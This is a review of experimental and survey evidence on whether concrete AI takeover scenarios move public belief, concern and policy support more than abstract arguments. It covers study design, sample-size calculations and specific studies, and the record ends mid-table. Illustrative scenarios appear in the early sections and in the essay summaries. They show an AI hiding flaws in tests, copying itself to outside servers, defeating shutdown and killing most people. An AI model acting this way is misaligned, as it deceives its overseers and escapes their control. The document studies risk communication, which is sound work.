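# Do Concrete AI Takeover Scenarios Persuade People? The Experimental Evidence

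## What would show that a concrete AI takeover scenario persuades?

An AI takeover scenario describes step by step how artificial intelligence systems could come to disempower or kill humanity. An abstract argument makes the case for the same danger from general premises, without describing a particular course of events. People who worry about AI use both, and some hope that a scenario will persuade readers whom an abstract argument does not. Survey researchers can test this by having some people read a scenario and others read something else, then comparing the two groups' answers.

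The demand for scenarios comes largely from doubters, who want to know how a takeover would happen. In September 2026, after researchers at the AI company Anthropic publicly warned that AI could kill off humanity, Axios's *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) asked, "So how would AI kill us all, exactly?" It listed broad pathways. People might use powerful AI to make weapons, or a rogue system might evade its overseers, copy itself and attack infrastructure. Axios did not say which of these would come first, or why nobody would stop it.

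One disappointed reader, in *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, made a similar complaint about Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, which argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. The reader found only a "completely abstract argument". But the book does contain a takeover scenario. Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, describes its three parts as the logical case, a story of how a takeover might happen, and a section on what to do. The story did not give the disappointed reader the detail they wanted. Because the book combines an argument with a story, we can't tell from its reception which of the two persuaded readers.

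Some sceptics want evidence, not a more concrete scenario. The reviewer in Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* wanted extraordinary evidence but found a "daisy chain of thought experiments". *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* points out that millions of people use AI systems every day and rarely, if ever, catch one plotting to kill everyone. Readers who think like this will probably see a new scenario as another thought experiment, however detailed it is. A scenario is more likely to persuade readers whose real objection is that they can't picture a takeover.

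The best-known reply to that objection is *AI 2027*, a long story, set out by date, about a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over its research. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) write that claims about the future are "often frustratingly vague" and that they tried to be as concrete and quantitative as possible. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and wrote two endings, one of them hopeful. They say their goal is predictive accuracy, not exhortation. Their co-author Scott Alexander was more open about the effect he wanted. In *Introducing AI 2027*, he hoped the scenario would make a short timeline feel plausible, or at least get people "talking specifics about why they disagree". A survey question about the likelihood of catastrophe could miss the second effect, because a reader who can now name the exact step they reject may still give the same answer as before.

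Other people who want AI regulated think such scenarios are a mistake. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that most people have a poor feel for exponential growth, so they dismiss a story like *AI 2027* as unrealistic. They predict this from general psychology and did not measure how readers respond to *AI 2027*.

### Four things "concrete" can mean

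The two forms are easiest to compare side by side. This is an abstract argument in 91 words:

Companies are building AI systems meant to exceed people at every kind of mental work. Nobody knows how to make sure that such a system has the aims its builders intended. A system with other aims would have reason to resist shutdown or correction, because either would keep it from achieving those aims. If it were also far better than people at planning, persuasion and engineering, people would probably fail to stop it. So if companies build such systems before anyone knows how to give them the intended aims, humanity could lose control over its future or go extinct.

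And this is a takeover scenario of the same length, invented for the comparison:

> In 2029 a company puts an AI system in charge of training its successor. The system hides a flaw in the tests, and the successor inherits aims that nobody chose. It copies itself to rented servers and pays for them by trading. Over two years governments and armies give it control of their logistics because their rivals already have. Robots it designed run the power stations and the ports. When officials try to switch it off, their orders have no effect. Food stops reaching the cities, and within months most people are dead.

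The scenario describes how disaster could happen, which the argument does not. It also has a date and an ending, is written without any "if" or "probably", and depicts the deaths of most people on Earth, which the argument only raises as a possibility. If the scenario's readers came away more worried, any of these differences could be the reason.

In writing on AI risk, "concrete" can refer to at least four properties, and evidence about one is easily mistaken for evidence about another. A text can specify a causal mechanism, meaning a chain of steps in which each explains the next. It can tell a story, which may absorb readers in a way psychologists call narrative transportation. It can present an identifiable person, such as a single named victim. Or it can describe a harm that is already happening. A text can easily have one of these properties without another. For example, a film in which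 the machines wake up and attack tells a story with hardly any causal mechanism.

Despite their title, Trippenbach and colleagues use "concrete" in the last of the four senses. Their "concrete" risks are things like lost jobs and chatbots that harm children, and they class takeover as abstract even when it is described in detail. They asked 1,063 Americans to choose among messages on six themes, and existential risk came last. This result shows which topics move people, but it doesn't show whether a message about extinction gets stronger when it explains how extinction would happen.

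To measure the effect of one property, a study has to vary that property and hold the others constant. Ward and Noetel did this for the identifiable person in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*. They wrote two short texts about each of several AI harms, including biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. One text followed an individual victim, and the other gave statistics on the scope of the problem. They drafted the texts with ChatGPT, then edited them to keep length and tone constant. Each of 1,794 people in the US, the UK and Australia read one text and rated their concern before and after. Every text raised concern, and the versions with a victim raised it more. The most compelling text was about a victim of an AI-designed nerve agent. No such event has happened, so an identifiable person can make a risk vivid even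 when the harm has not yet occurred.

The same method would work for testing the effect of mechanism. A researcher could keep the opening and ending of the 91-word scenario and replace the middle with an equal number of words about the mood in the capital that year. Readers would still get a story with the same deaths, but no account of how one event led to another.

### Belief, worry and policy

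A scenario could change three outcomes, and studies often measure only one or two of them. Perceived likelihood is how likely a person says an AI catastrophe is, given as a probability or a rating. Concern is how worried the person says they are. Policy support is stated approval of measures such as regulation, testing rules or a pause.

People's estimate of the risk, their worry about it and their support for rules may not rise together. Someone who thinks extinction has a 5% chance, which is plenty to worry about, might become more frightened by a scenario without raising that estimate. Someone who comes to see catastrophe as nearly certain may decide that rules are pointless. People also support rules for reasons unrelated to takeover, which may explain much of the support in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In that poll, 86% of Americans favoured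 making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development, and 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, against 33% who were more concerned about autonomous AI agents.

People can also believe that AI threatens humanity without treating it as a priority. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May and June 2026. In that poll, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters polled thought extinction from AI was likely and did not put AI in their top two.

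An experiment on other topics found that stories which make a risk feel closer can have very different effects on policy attitudes. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an AI tool that helps people write a story about their own life under some policy future, such as a long wait for a specialist after cuts to medical training, or a cyberattack on satellites. They measured effects in standard deviations (SDs), a measure of how widely answers vary. Compared with reading an expert-written story on the same topic, writing with the tool made the risk feel closer to home by nearly the same amount for science funding (0.36 SD) and satellites (0.38 SD). But policy attitudes moved by 0.16 SD for science funding and 0.54 SD for satellites, so the size of the first effect did not predict the size of the second. A study showing that a takeover scenario frightens people therefore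 does not show that they now favour a pause or think takeover is more likely.

### What each kind of study can show

The simplest design is to ask people the same questions before and after they encounter a message. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) used this design with the audience of a Harvard book talk on March 11, 2026. Such a study measures people's views at a real event. But those people chose to attend, and if their answers change, it is hard to know why. The cause could be the speaker's arguments, the mood of the room, or just an hour spent thinking about the subject.

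Random assignment deals with much of this. Because chance decides who reads what, the groups start out alike on average in age, politics, prior worry and anything else that wasn't measured. Apart from chance variation, any later difference between them is then due to what they read. One group is usually a control group, which gets no message or an unrelated one. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or one of three groups that each read an article on AI risk with a different emotional tone.

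Researchers can combine the two designs. Participants in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) answered questions, read one of several briefing packets and answered again. The main packets differed in how humanlike they made AI systems sound. The researchers added a "Doomsday" packet of articles about severe, large-scale risks to check that a single reading session could shift answers at all. This is a sensible precaution because, if a subtle message has no effect but a blunt one does, the questions were able to detect a change.

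Random assignment does not remove demand effects, which are changes in answers that come from participants sensing what the researcher wants. Someone who has just read about the end of humanity can guess the desired answer to a question about how dangerous AI is, while someone in a control group who read about gardening has no such clue. Ashkinaze and colleagues handled this with two comparison groups. One read a story on the same policy topic, so its members could guess the desired answer just as easily and the guessing should roughly cancel out. The other used the same writing tool on an unrelated subject, such as meeting a celebrity. The tool's effect on closeness was 0.80 and 0.90 SD against unrelated writing, more than double its effect against the story on the same topic. Demand effects don't account for all of that gap, since the story itself presumably had some effect. Still, the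 comparison group is the first thing to check when interpreting any effect in this field.

Effects measured in SDs can be converted to points on the original scale. Suppose people rate the likelihood of catastrophe on a slider from 0 to 100, and their answers have an SD of 25 points. An effect of 0.23 SD is then just under 6 points. If the answers follow a bell curve, that moves a person from the middle of the control group to about the 59th percentile. An effect of 0.10 SD is 2.5 points, which moves the same person to the 54th percentile.

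### The ideal test

Nobody appears to have published the experiment that would settle this question. It would randomly assign each participant to read a takeover scenario, an abstract argument or an unrelated text, all of equal length. The scenario and the argument should end in the same catastrophe, come from the same named author, and either both call for a policy or both leave it out. Participants would answer questions about perceived likelihood, concern and policy support after reading and again some weeks later, since an effect that fades within a month matters little to anyone who wants to change policy.

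If the scenario and the argument both persuade readers more than the unrelated text does, and do about equally well, then reading about AI risk persuades people and the form makes no detectable difference. If the scenario beats the argument only on concern, it frightens readers more without convincing them more. If its readers end up less convinced than those who read the unrelated text, the scenario has caused a backlash. Even if the scenario clearly does best, the effect could come from the mechanism it describes, its story form, or both. Separating them requires a fourth group that reads the same causal steps as a dry technical explanation.

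One scenario is also not enough. *On thinking about AI risks concretely* lists how humanity dies in several well-known scenarios, and the causes have little in common. In *AI 2027* the cause is bioweapons and drones, in another story it is mirror-life mould and conventional war, and in a third people lose the basic necessities of survival. An experiment with a single text could easily measure only whether readers find one particular cause, such as drones, plausible. Using several scenarios and several arguments, assigned at random within the scenario group and the argument group, would guard against that.

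Then there is the number of participants. Two groups of *n* people differ by chance alone with a standard error of √(2/*n*), measured in SDs. To count as significant at the usual 5% level, a difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors. To clear that bar in 80% of attempts, which researchers call 80% power, the true effect must lie another 0.84 standard errors above it. So the true effect *d* has to equal 2.8 × √(2/*n*), and solving for *n* gives:

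*n* per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

| True difference between two groups | People per group | Total for three groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 SD | 25 | 75 |
| 0.36 SD | 122 | 366 |
| 0.23 SD | 297 | 891 |
| 0.15 SD | 698 | 2,094 |
| 0.10 SD | 1,570 | 4,710 |

Because the formula squares the effect, halving the effect quadruples the required sample. This matters because the difference between a scenario and an argument, the main comparison of interest, will probably be smaller than the difference between either one and the gardening text. About 300 people per group will be enough if a scenario beats an argument by 0.23 SD. If the true advantage is 0.10 SD, a study of that size will usually miss it, and someone may then wrongly report that scenarios work no better than arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), an expert survey, had a similar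 problem. Participants who read AI safety material became slightly more concerned, but the data were too weak to show whether the reading had any effect.

The follow-up requires a still larger sample. If 30% of participants fail to return, the researchers need to start with about 2,240 per group to detect 0.10 SD at the end. Asking everyone the same questions beforehand reduces the number needed. If first and second answers correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the first cuts the required sample roughly in half, to about 800 per group before allowing for dropouts. But participants who have just rated the danger of AI, read about it and then met the same question again will have a fair idea of what the study is about.

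### Where the public starts

Any test run now would involve a public that is already worried about AI. In the Quinnipiac poll released on September 30, 2026, 38% of Americans were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, 35% were somewhat concerned, and 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys of randomly recruited people and found more negative than positive views of AI in every one. In the Pew Research Center survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned. In 2021, the ratio of the first group to the second was about two to one.

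How likely people think an AI catastrophe is depends heavily on the question they are asked. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a mid-September *Politico* poll of 2,064 adults. In the poll, 17% called the destruction of humanity by advanced AI "almost certain", 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate, so 63% saw at least a moderate risk. 48% wanted to pause development and 31% wanted to continue.

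Far fewer people bring AI up unprompted. Since December 2022 the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tracks awareness of such dangers, has asked Americans to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within a century. It counts anyone who mentions AI, robots or computers as aware. The share was 7% in the first round, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in 2026, according to *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*. Each round had only 300 participants, which gives a margin of error of about five points on the latest figure. Otto, who wrote up the December 2025 round, called the method rough and noted that some participants did not take every question seriously. The participants came from Prolific, a website where people sign up to take surveys for pay, and Roser excludes such opt-in samples because they can be badly biased. The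 upward trend is more trustworthy than any single figure. Ward and Noetel also recruited on Prolific, as did Ashkinaze and colleagues. An opt-in sample is less of a problem for an experiment, because random assignment keeps the comparison between groups fair, but the size of an effect may be different in the whole country.

High starting concern limits what a study can detect, a problem called a ceiling effect. If Quinnipiac's four answers were scored from 1 to 4 and a message made every respondent one full step more worried, the average would rise by only about 0.6 of a step, because the 38% who are already "very concerned" have no higher answer to give. Ashkinaze and colleagues switched to sliders from 0 to 100 in their second experiment partly to reduce this effect. Another remedy is to look at people whose concern can still rise. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry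 about AI ending humanity*, concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. Some outcomes are also far from a ceiling. Just 30% of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, and hardly anyone treats AI as a top issue.

Familiarity is a related problem, because a control group in late 2026 has probably already read about rogue AI. In the science-funding experiment, people who knew little about the subject shifted their policy attitudes by 0.32 SD compared with readers of the expert's story, while people who knew more hardly shifted theirs. If the same is true of AI risk, a scenario that changed minds in 2023, when 12% of participants named AI unprompted, could have noticeably less effect on people who have since heard the case many times.

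## How far do general arguments and warnings about AI move people?

Existing warnings about AI move readers a little, and a takeover scenario has to do better than that. In studies of long essays, arguments a few sentences long, and news headlines, the average answer rose by between 1% and 7% of the length of the scale. Some of that rise may have little to do with what the messages said, because the answers of people who read something irrelevant also shifted.

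### Essays on a blog in 2016

In September 2016 Scott Alexander, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, was trying to write a persuasive essay about AI risk and wanted to know whether someone else had already written a better one. In *AI Persuasion Experiment*, a post on his blog Slate Star Codex, he asked readers to look at "somebody's essay explaining AI risk" and answer some questions. He especially wanted people who thought the subject was stupid. At the time, Alexander could still write in his own essay, *Superintelligence FAQ*, that no AI in the world could pass a first-grade reading comprehension test.

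Which essay participants read depended on the last digit of their birth date, which is unrelated to views on AI and so works almost as well as random assignment. Those with a 0 or 1 read *The Road to Superintelligence* by the blogger Tim Urban, those with a 2 or 3 read a draft of Alexander's FAQ, those with a 4 or 5 read an essay by Lyle Cantor, and those with a 6 or 7 read one by Michael Cohen. The rest, the control group, read the physicist Sean Carroll on whether we live in a simulation, a topic unrelated to AI risk. Alexander removed the authors' names, and 67% of readers had no idea who had written their essay. 70% said they read the whole essay, which is pretty good for essays of this length.

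Alexander chose his main question in advance: "Overall, how concerned are you about AI risk?", on a scale from 1 to 10. About half of the participants answered it both before and after reading. The rest answered it only after, because he worried that people who had already given a number would stick to it, or would know which number to raise if they wanted to please him. A month later, in *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* on Slate Star Codex, he reported that the two groups had similar results, so he pooled them.

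Concern rose by 0.5 points on average. After reading, all five groups averaged between 5 and 6. The four AI essays together produced more concern than Carroll's by a statistically significant margin, but they did not differ significantly from one another.

The half point is the change from before reading to after, whereas the effect of the essays is the gap between their readers and Carroll's. Alexander showed that gap on a chart without giving a number. PedroS, a reader of the blog, went through the data and counted between 62% and 64% of each AI essay's readers as persuaded, compared with 50% of Carroll's. PedroS did not explain which answers went into the tally, so the exact figures are uncertain. If they are roughly right, though, most of the people who became more concerned might have done so after reading about anything, perhaps because spending half an hour on a survey about AI risk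 is enough to raise concern.

The comparison with Carroll may also have made the AI essays look more persuasive than they were. Participants expected an essay on AI risk, and some took Carroll's for a weak one. One remembered thinking that if this argument had been carefully chosen, there might not be many good ones. Another said it gave them a new reason to doubt that humans could simulate human-level intelligence at all. Reactions like these would lower the control group's answers and widen the gap. A third reader suggested fixing this by adding a group that answers the questions twice and reads nothing in between.

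The result may also reflect demand effects, where participants give the answers they think the researcher wants. The AI essays were plainly written to persuade, and a blogger the participants liked was asking the questions. One commenter wondered whether the result would replicate with "someone less beloved" in charge. Leaving out the first round of questions for half the sample doesn't solve this problem, because a polite reader can give a generous answer whether or not they were asked before.

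### Did any of the essays describe a takeover?

At least two of the four did, in a small way. Alexander's FAQ sketches how a single AI could defeat humanity. It might write a virus that infects every computer in the world and fills their spare memory with pieces of the AI. It would then control the computers that target nuclear weapons, and could force people to bargain until it had the resources to build its own industry. The sketch gives a causal mechanism, but it takes up one paragraph of a long essay and has no dates or characters. Cantor's essay contains a parable about a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that wants only to make paperclips and becomes clever enough to take over the world.

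Urban wrote the most vivid of the takeover stories, but the group assigned his work probably didn't read it. The story is in the second part of his two-part series, and Alexander assigned only the first. Guan (2015), in *Wait But Why*, recommended the two parts together as a primer for the layperson. In the story, a start-up builds an AI called Turry to write friendly marketing notes by hand (Wait But Why, 2015). The staff connect Turry to the internet for an hour. A month later everyone on Earth starts coughing, and by the end of the day humanity is extinct, while Turry goes on to cover the planet with stacks of notes.

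Urban's readers, who apparently got no takeover story, became about as concerned as Alexander's and Cantor's readers, who got a short one. But the essays differed in almost every other way too, so we can't conclude that the story adds nothing. Cantor said his essay was about a fifth as long as the others. It was also dry and academic, while Urban's was full of jokes and cartoonish graphs.

The experiment was also too small to rule out a useful difference between essays. About 3,600 people took part, roughly 725 per essay. By the formula in the previous section, an experiment with groups of that size will usually detect a difference of 0.15 SD. If the answers had an SD of 2.5 points, which is plausible on a ten-point scale, 0.15 SD is about 0.37 points, or three quarters of the before-and-after rise. If one essay had raised concern by 0.3 points more than another, the experiment would have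 missed the difference more than a third of the time.

Readers' opinions of the writing were a poor guide to its effect. In the comments, one person called Cantor's essay "absolutely terribly written", and another found Urban's unlabelled graphs so bad that they would normally have given up after two paragraphs. A third stopped reading Cantor's essay at the paperclip parable because he told readers what they were thinking about it and was wrong in this reader's case. These complaints aren't reflected in the averages measured straight after reading. People who comment on a blog post have strong feelings, while an experiment also includes everyone else.

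### Which steps people doubted

Alexander also asked about the separate claims that make up the argument, again on a scale from 1 to 10. These are the average ratings across the sample:

| How likely is it that... | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| we invent human-level AI before 2100? | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| human-level AI becomes superintelligent within 30 years? | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| human-level AI becomes superintelligent within one year? | 4.8 | 5.2 |
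| a superintelligent AI turns hostile to humanity? | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| a hostile superintelligence defeats humans? | 6.8 | 7.1 |

Every nonzero change was statistically significant. Alexander concluded that the weak points were the claims that human-level AI would arrive this century and that it would lead very quickly to superintelligence. He found less resistance than he had expected to the idea that a war with a superintelligence would go badly for humans.

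Takeover scenarios usually devote most of their words to that last claim. The short scenario in the previous section is almost entirely about how the AI wins, so it would have explained at length something that Alexander's readers found fairly likely before they read anything. A story like *AI 2027*, which follows a company's AI systems as they take over its research, comes closer to addressing what these readers doubted. But doubt about whether human-level AI would arrive by 2100 is the most dated part of the result, and people who don't read blogs about AI may well doubt other steps. Somebody who asks how a computer program could possibly kill everyone is questioning the step that Alexander's readers accepted.

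People gave ratings on a scale from 1 ("very unlikely") to 10 ("very likely"), which can't be read directly as probabilities. A 1 could mean one chance in ten or one in ten thousand, and a commenter who looked at the data found that 15% to 20% of people chose 1 or 10 on the questions the commenter checked. If we nonetheless treat each rating as a number of tenths, the ratings for human-level AI this century, superintelligence within 30 years, hostility and defeat multiply to 0.57 × 0.73 × 0.64 × 0.68, or about 18%. The ratings after reading give about 21%. Neither figure is a real estimate, because averages don't multiply like one person's beliefs, but the calculation shows how several small changes along a chain could combine into a slightly larger change at the end.

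Alexander could not see that essays raised ratings more for the steps they emphasized, such as fast progress, than for other steps, though the data were noisy. He suggested that people who became more convinced in general had nudged up every answer. A commenter suggested instead that logical arguments weren't persuading anybody and that reading any essay on AI risk simply brought the subject to mind. On either account, a step-by-step description of takeover would raise the ratings for every step by about as much as any other essay would.

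Believing every step of the argument didn't guarantee concern either. One reader found four participants who gave a 10 to human-level AI, to hostility and to human defeat, but rated their concern at 1 or 2. They may have been joking, or they may have assumed that clever people were dealing with the problem, since one of the questions asked only what would happen if nobody made a particular effort to prevent it.

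### What was left after a month

Alexander invited everyone back a month later. Average concern had initially risen by roughly 0.5 points and had since fallen by roughly 0.2, leaving about two thirds of the effect. Readers of all four AI essays were still significantly more concerned than Carroll's readers. Concern had fallen most among Cantor's readers, which Alexander attributed to noise.

By a commenter's count, 3,627 people took the first survey and 2,347 took the second, so 35% dropped out. The commenter asked whether the dropouts might be people who found the idea so unpleasant that they didn't want to think about it again. If so, the follow-up overstates how much of the effect lasted. If every dropout had returned to their original answer, the average rise across all participants would be about 0.2 points instead of 0.3. That is a fairly pessimistic assumption, and at least one person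 dropped out because they didn't see the invitation in time. Even so, an effect that lasts a month is more than many persuasion experiments can show, and most studies of AI risk messages have no follow-up.

A bigger problem is that most of these people already knew about the debate over AI risk. Only about 2% had never heard of it, and 60% said they knew it at least fairly well. Alexander looked separately at the roughly 1,000 people who had only "a little familiarity" with it and found that their concern rose by 0.8 points. He thought this was too close to 0.5 to mean much in a smaller group, but it is in the direction you'd expect. A general audience might therefore move more than half a point. But these were people who read long essays for fun, and most of a general audience would never finish a long essay about superintelligence.

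### A few sentences, and a great deal of noise

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, tried something much shorter in 2024. Katja Grace and Nathan Young had written up ten arguments that AI threatens humanity, and they wondered whether the ones they found weakest would also fail with the public. They ran four online polls of about 570 Americans in total, with 500 in the largest. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, their write-up, calls the exercise small and scrappy.

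Participants first estimated the probability that very advanced AI "causes humanity to go extinct or be substantially disempowered". They then read one argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again. The arguments, which AI Impacts also published on its wiki, are very abstract. One of them, about highly capable AI systems with the wrong goals, closely resembles the 91-word argument in the previous section.

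Participants' initial estimates of the chance of extinction were surprisingly high, with an average of 24% and a median of 11%. A minority with very high estimates pulled the average up. One reader of the results doubted that the typical person really expects an 11% chance of extinction, arguing that the world would look quite different if they did.

After reading an argument in the main poll, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. Across the ten real arguments, the average rose by only about 1.3% (presumably percentage points). With 500 participants, about 100 people raised their estimate and 75 lowered it. If those people had moved up or down at random, a split at least that uneven would occur six or seven times in a hundred, so it isn't certain that the arguments had any effect in the intended direction.

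The results for the control argument weaken the evidence further. Grace and Young introduced it in the same words as the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it only argued that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments. It ranked third from last for raising estimates, ahead of two real arguments. Some people evidently respond to being told they will see an argument, without paying much attention to what it says. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 for how compelling it was and then cut their estimate from 26% to zero.

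Grace and Young also ranked the arguments by how far they raised estimates. Those that raised them most were about ordinary human affairs getting out of hand: people using AI to pursue goals that others would find catastrophic, AI speeding up the invention of dangerous tools, and events moving too fast for anyone to control. Arguments about AI as a rival came next, including the comparison with humans displacing other species. Most of this ranking is probably luck, so it is weak evidence that the public fears misuse more than takeover. Eleven arguments were shared among 500 people, so only about 45 read each one. With groups that small, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 SD or more, and one message of this length is unlikely to beat another by that much.

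The appeal to expert opinion did worst, although people who worry about AI often use it in public. Participants were told that experts often put a substantial probability on extinction, with 5% given as an example. A commenter noticed that this is lower than the participants' own estimates, which may explain the result. Someone who had just answered 20% and then learned that experts say 5% had good reason to lower their estimate. We therefore can't conclude much from this result about whether experts can persuade people who start with a lower estimate.

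### What a list of objections did

In the first of the four polls, Grace and Young listed a few counterarguments under each argument. Under the one about AI systems with goals of their own, for example, the wiki version includes the objection that the same reasoning would make companies a threat to human existence. Of the 40 people in this poll, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 didn't change it. If the 28 who changed their estimates had been equally likely to go up or down, a split at least this uneven would happen about once in 80 polls. Many of those who lowered their estimate said they had found the argument fairly compelling. When Grace and Young removed the counterarguments in later polls, estimates went up overall.

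People were not randomly assigned to see the objections or not, so something else about the first poll could be responsible, and 40 people is a tiny sample. Nothing on the page answered the objections, either. One commenter proposed following each objection with a reply, which might bring the effect back to near zero or might reverse it again.

Even with those reservations, this is the most practically important result in the polls, because nearly every test of an AI risk message shows people only one side. Outside a survey, someone who reads a takeover scenario can find many replies to it within minutes, and a sceptic who asked for the scenario probably already knew a few. An average rise of 1.3 points without any opposing argument is likely to be close to the best case for a message this short.

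How participants entered their answers also mattered. Some typed a number, some dragged a slider and some clicked a button that covered a range such as 5% to 25%. Slider users changed their answers far more often, both upwards and downwards. Grace and Young attribute this to the difficulty of hitting the same spot twice without remembering where it was, which would mean that some people who seemed to change their minds had not. Button users gave much lower initial estimates, possibly because buttons marked "less than 1%" and "1% to 5%" made small numbers seem reasonable. Two polls that ask for the probability of an AI catastrophe in different formats can therefore get different results even when people's beliefs are the same, and a before-and-after study that uses a slider needs a control group to measure how much of the change comes from imprecise slider placement.

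### Five headlines

The largest experiments on the subject used the most minimal messages. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) recruited 10,800 people through Prolific in three rounds between February and June 2024: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Nobody took part twice.

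Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. They randomly assigned people to see five headlines, each with its opening text, on one of three subjects: AI as a threat to human existence, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or the benefits of AI. A control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the three sets would differ in subject but not in tone.

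In the first round, participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a given problem. People who had read the extinction headlines rated AI's capability to cause existential harm 0.28 points higher than the control group did, and in the third round the difference was 0.25 points. Both results are solid. Participants in the third round also answered the same question on a scale from 1 to 10. The difference there was 0.31 points, which is a much smaller effect because the scale is more than twice as long.

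That last figure, a difference of 0.31 points, also failed a stricter test. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three rounds. If none of them were true, three or four would still pass the usual 5% threshold by luck, so the researchers adjusted their results to allow for this. A *p*-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. It rose from 0.04 before the adjustment to 0.25 after it, which is weak evidence.

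It is unclear whether answers to the capability question reflect what people think AI "will cause" or what they think it will "be capable of causing". Someone might think that AI could destroy humanity but won't. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this problem after the first round and added separate questions about how likely each outcome was within the next ten years and how significant its impact would be. But the effects they spell out for those two questions concern immediate harms. The extinction headlines clearly made people somewhat more willing to say that AI could cause a catastrophe, but this doesn't show that the headlines led them to expect one within ten years.

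The results fairly clearly fail to support the complaint that prompted the research, since extinction headlines did not reliably lower people's ratings of immediate harms. In the second round they seemed to reduce the perceived impact of those harms by 0.42 points out of ten, just short of significance after the adjustment, but in the larger third round the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction and could easily have been chance. In the first round they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms by 0.18 points, almost two thirds of their effect on existential harm. Alexander's readers similarly raised their ratings for nearly every step, whatever their essay had emphasised. In both cases people seem to have come away with a slightly more negative view of AI in general.

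Participants in the third round rated existential risks as less likely than immediate ones, whatever they had read. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* quotes Gilardi as saying that people are "much more worried" about present risks than about future catastrophes. The ratings don't quite establish that, because they show only what people thought AI could do and would probably do. A person can consider job losses far more likely than extinction and still worry more about extinction.

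Participants also rated the impact that existential risks would have if they came about as roughly equal to the impact of immediate harms and of AI's benefits. Taken at face value, this means that the end of humanity would matter about as much as biased software. Participants may have rated everything so highly that the scale left no room to rate extinction higher, or perhaps they read statements about "existential risk" without picturing what those would involve. If the second explanation is right, scenarios could help because, unlike headlines, they describe what happens to people.

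### The size of the target

One can compare these results by dividing each change by the length of its scale, which is nine points for a scale from 1 to 10.

| Message | What people rated | Compared with | Change | Share of scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long essay (Slate Star Codex) | Concern, 1–10 | Before reading | 0.5 | 5.6% |
| Short argument (AI Impacts) | Probability of extinction or disempowerment, 0–100% | Before reading | 1.3 | 1.3% |
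| Five headlines (Hoes and Gilardi, first round) | AI's capability to cause existential harm, 1–5 | No headlines | 0.28 | 7.0% |
| Five headlines (third round) | Same, 1–5 | No headlines | 0.25 | 6.3% |
| Five headlines (third round) | Same, 1–10 | No headlines | 0.31 | 3.4% |

The results in the table aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that five headlines persuade people more than a long essay. The essay readers rated their own worry, most of them had known the arguments for years, and their half-point rise includes any increase that would have happened without the essay. The headline readers answered a question that closely matched what they had just read. The only probability in the table moved least, which fits the idea that it is easier to get people to say AI is dangerous than to change how likely they think a disaster is. But that row also has the shortest arguments and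 the noisiest data, so the difference could have other causes.

These results give a rough idea of how many readers a test of a scenario against an argument would need. The most generous reading of the half point from 2016 is a true effect of 0.2 SD. If a scenario worked twice as well as an essay, its advantage would also be 0.2 SD, and a researcher would need about 390 readers per group to have a good chance of detecting it. If it worked 50% better than an essay, which would still be a success by the standards of this field, its advantage would be 0.1 SD and the researcher would need about 1,570 readers per group. Even with a popular blog and thousands of willing readers, Alexander had fewer than half that many for each essay.

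## What happens when people receive a full account of AI takeover?

The closest study to a direct comparison between a takeover scenario and an abstract argument had 25 readers for each text. Those who read the scenario reported more concern, but the difference could be due to chance. Most other studies that look relevant used different material, such as a talk built on analogies or a news clip in which an expert called for a pause.

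### A story against an argument

Noah Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* describes a pilot study of four short texts, each adapted from writing that had seemed to persuade sceptics. Wilson wants a mass movement for AI safety and had found it hard to convince friends and family that the danger was more than science fiction. Eighty participants came from Prolific and 20 were friends and family. Each person read one text and said how it had affected them.

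| Text | Average time spent | Rise in concern | Rise in support for regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts are worried | 1 min 37 s | 1.52 | 1.56 |
| AI systems pursue goals too literally | 3 min 5 s | 1.24 | 1.60 |
| A child must hire someone to run a huge company | 3 min 11 s | 1.36 | 1.60 |
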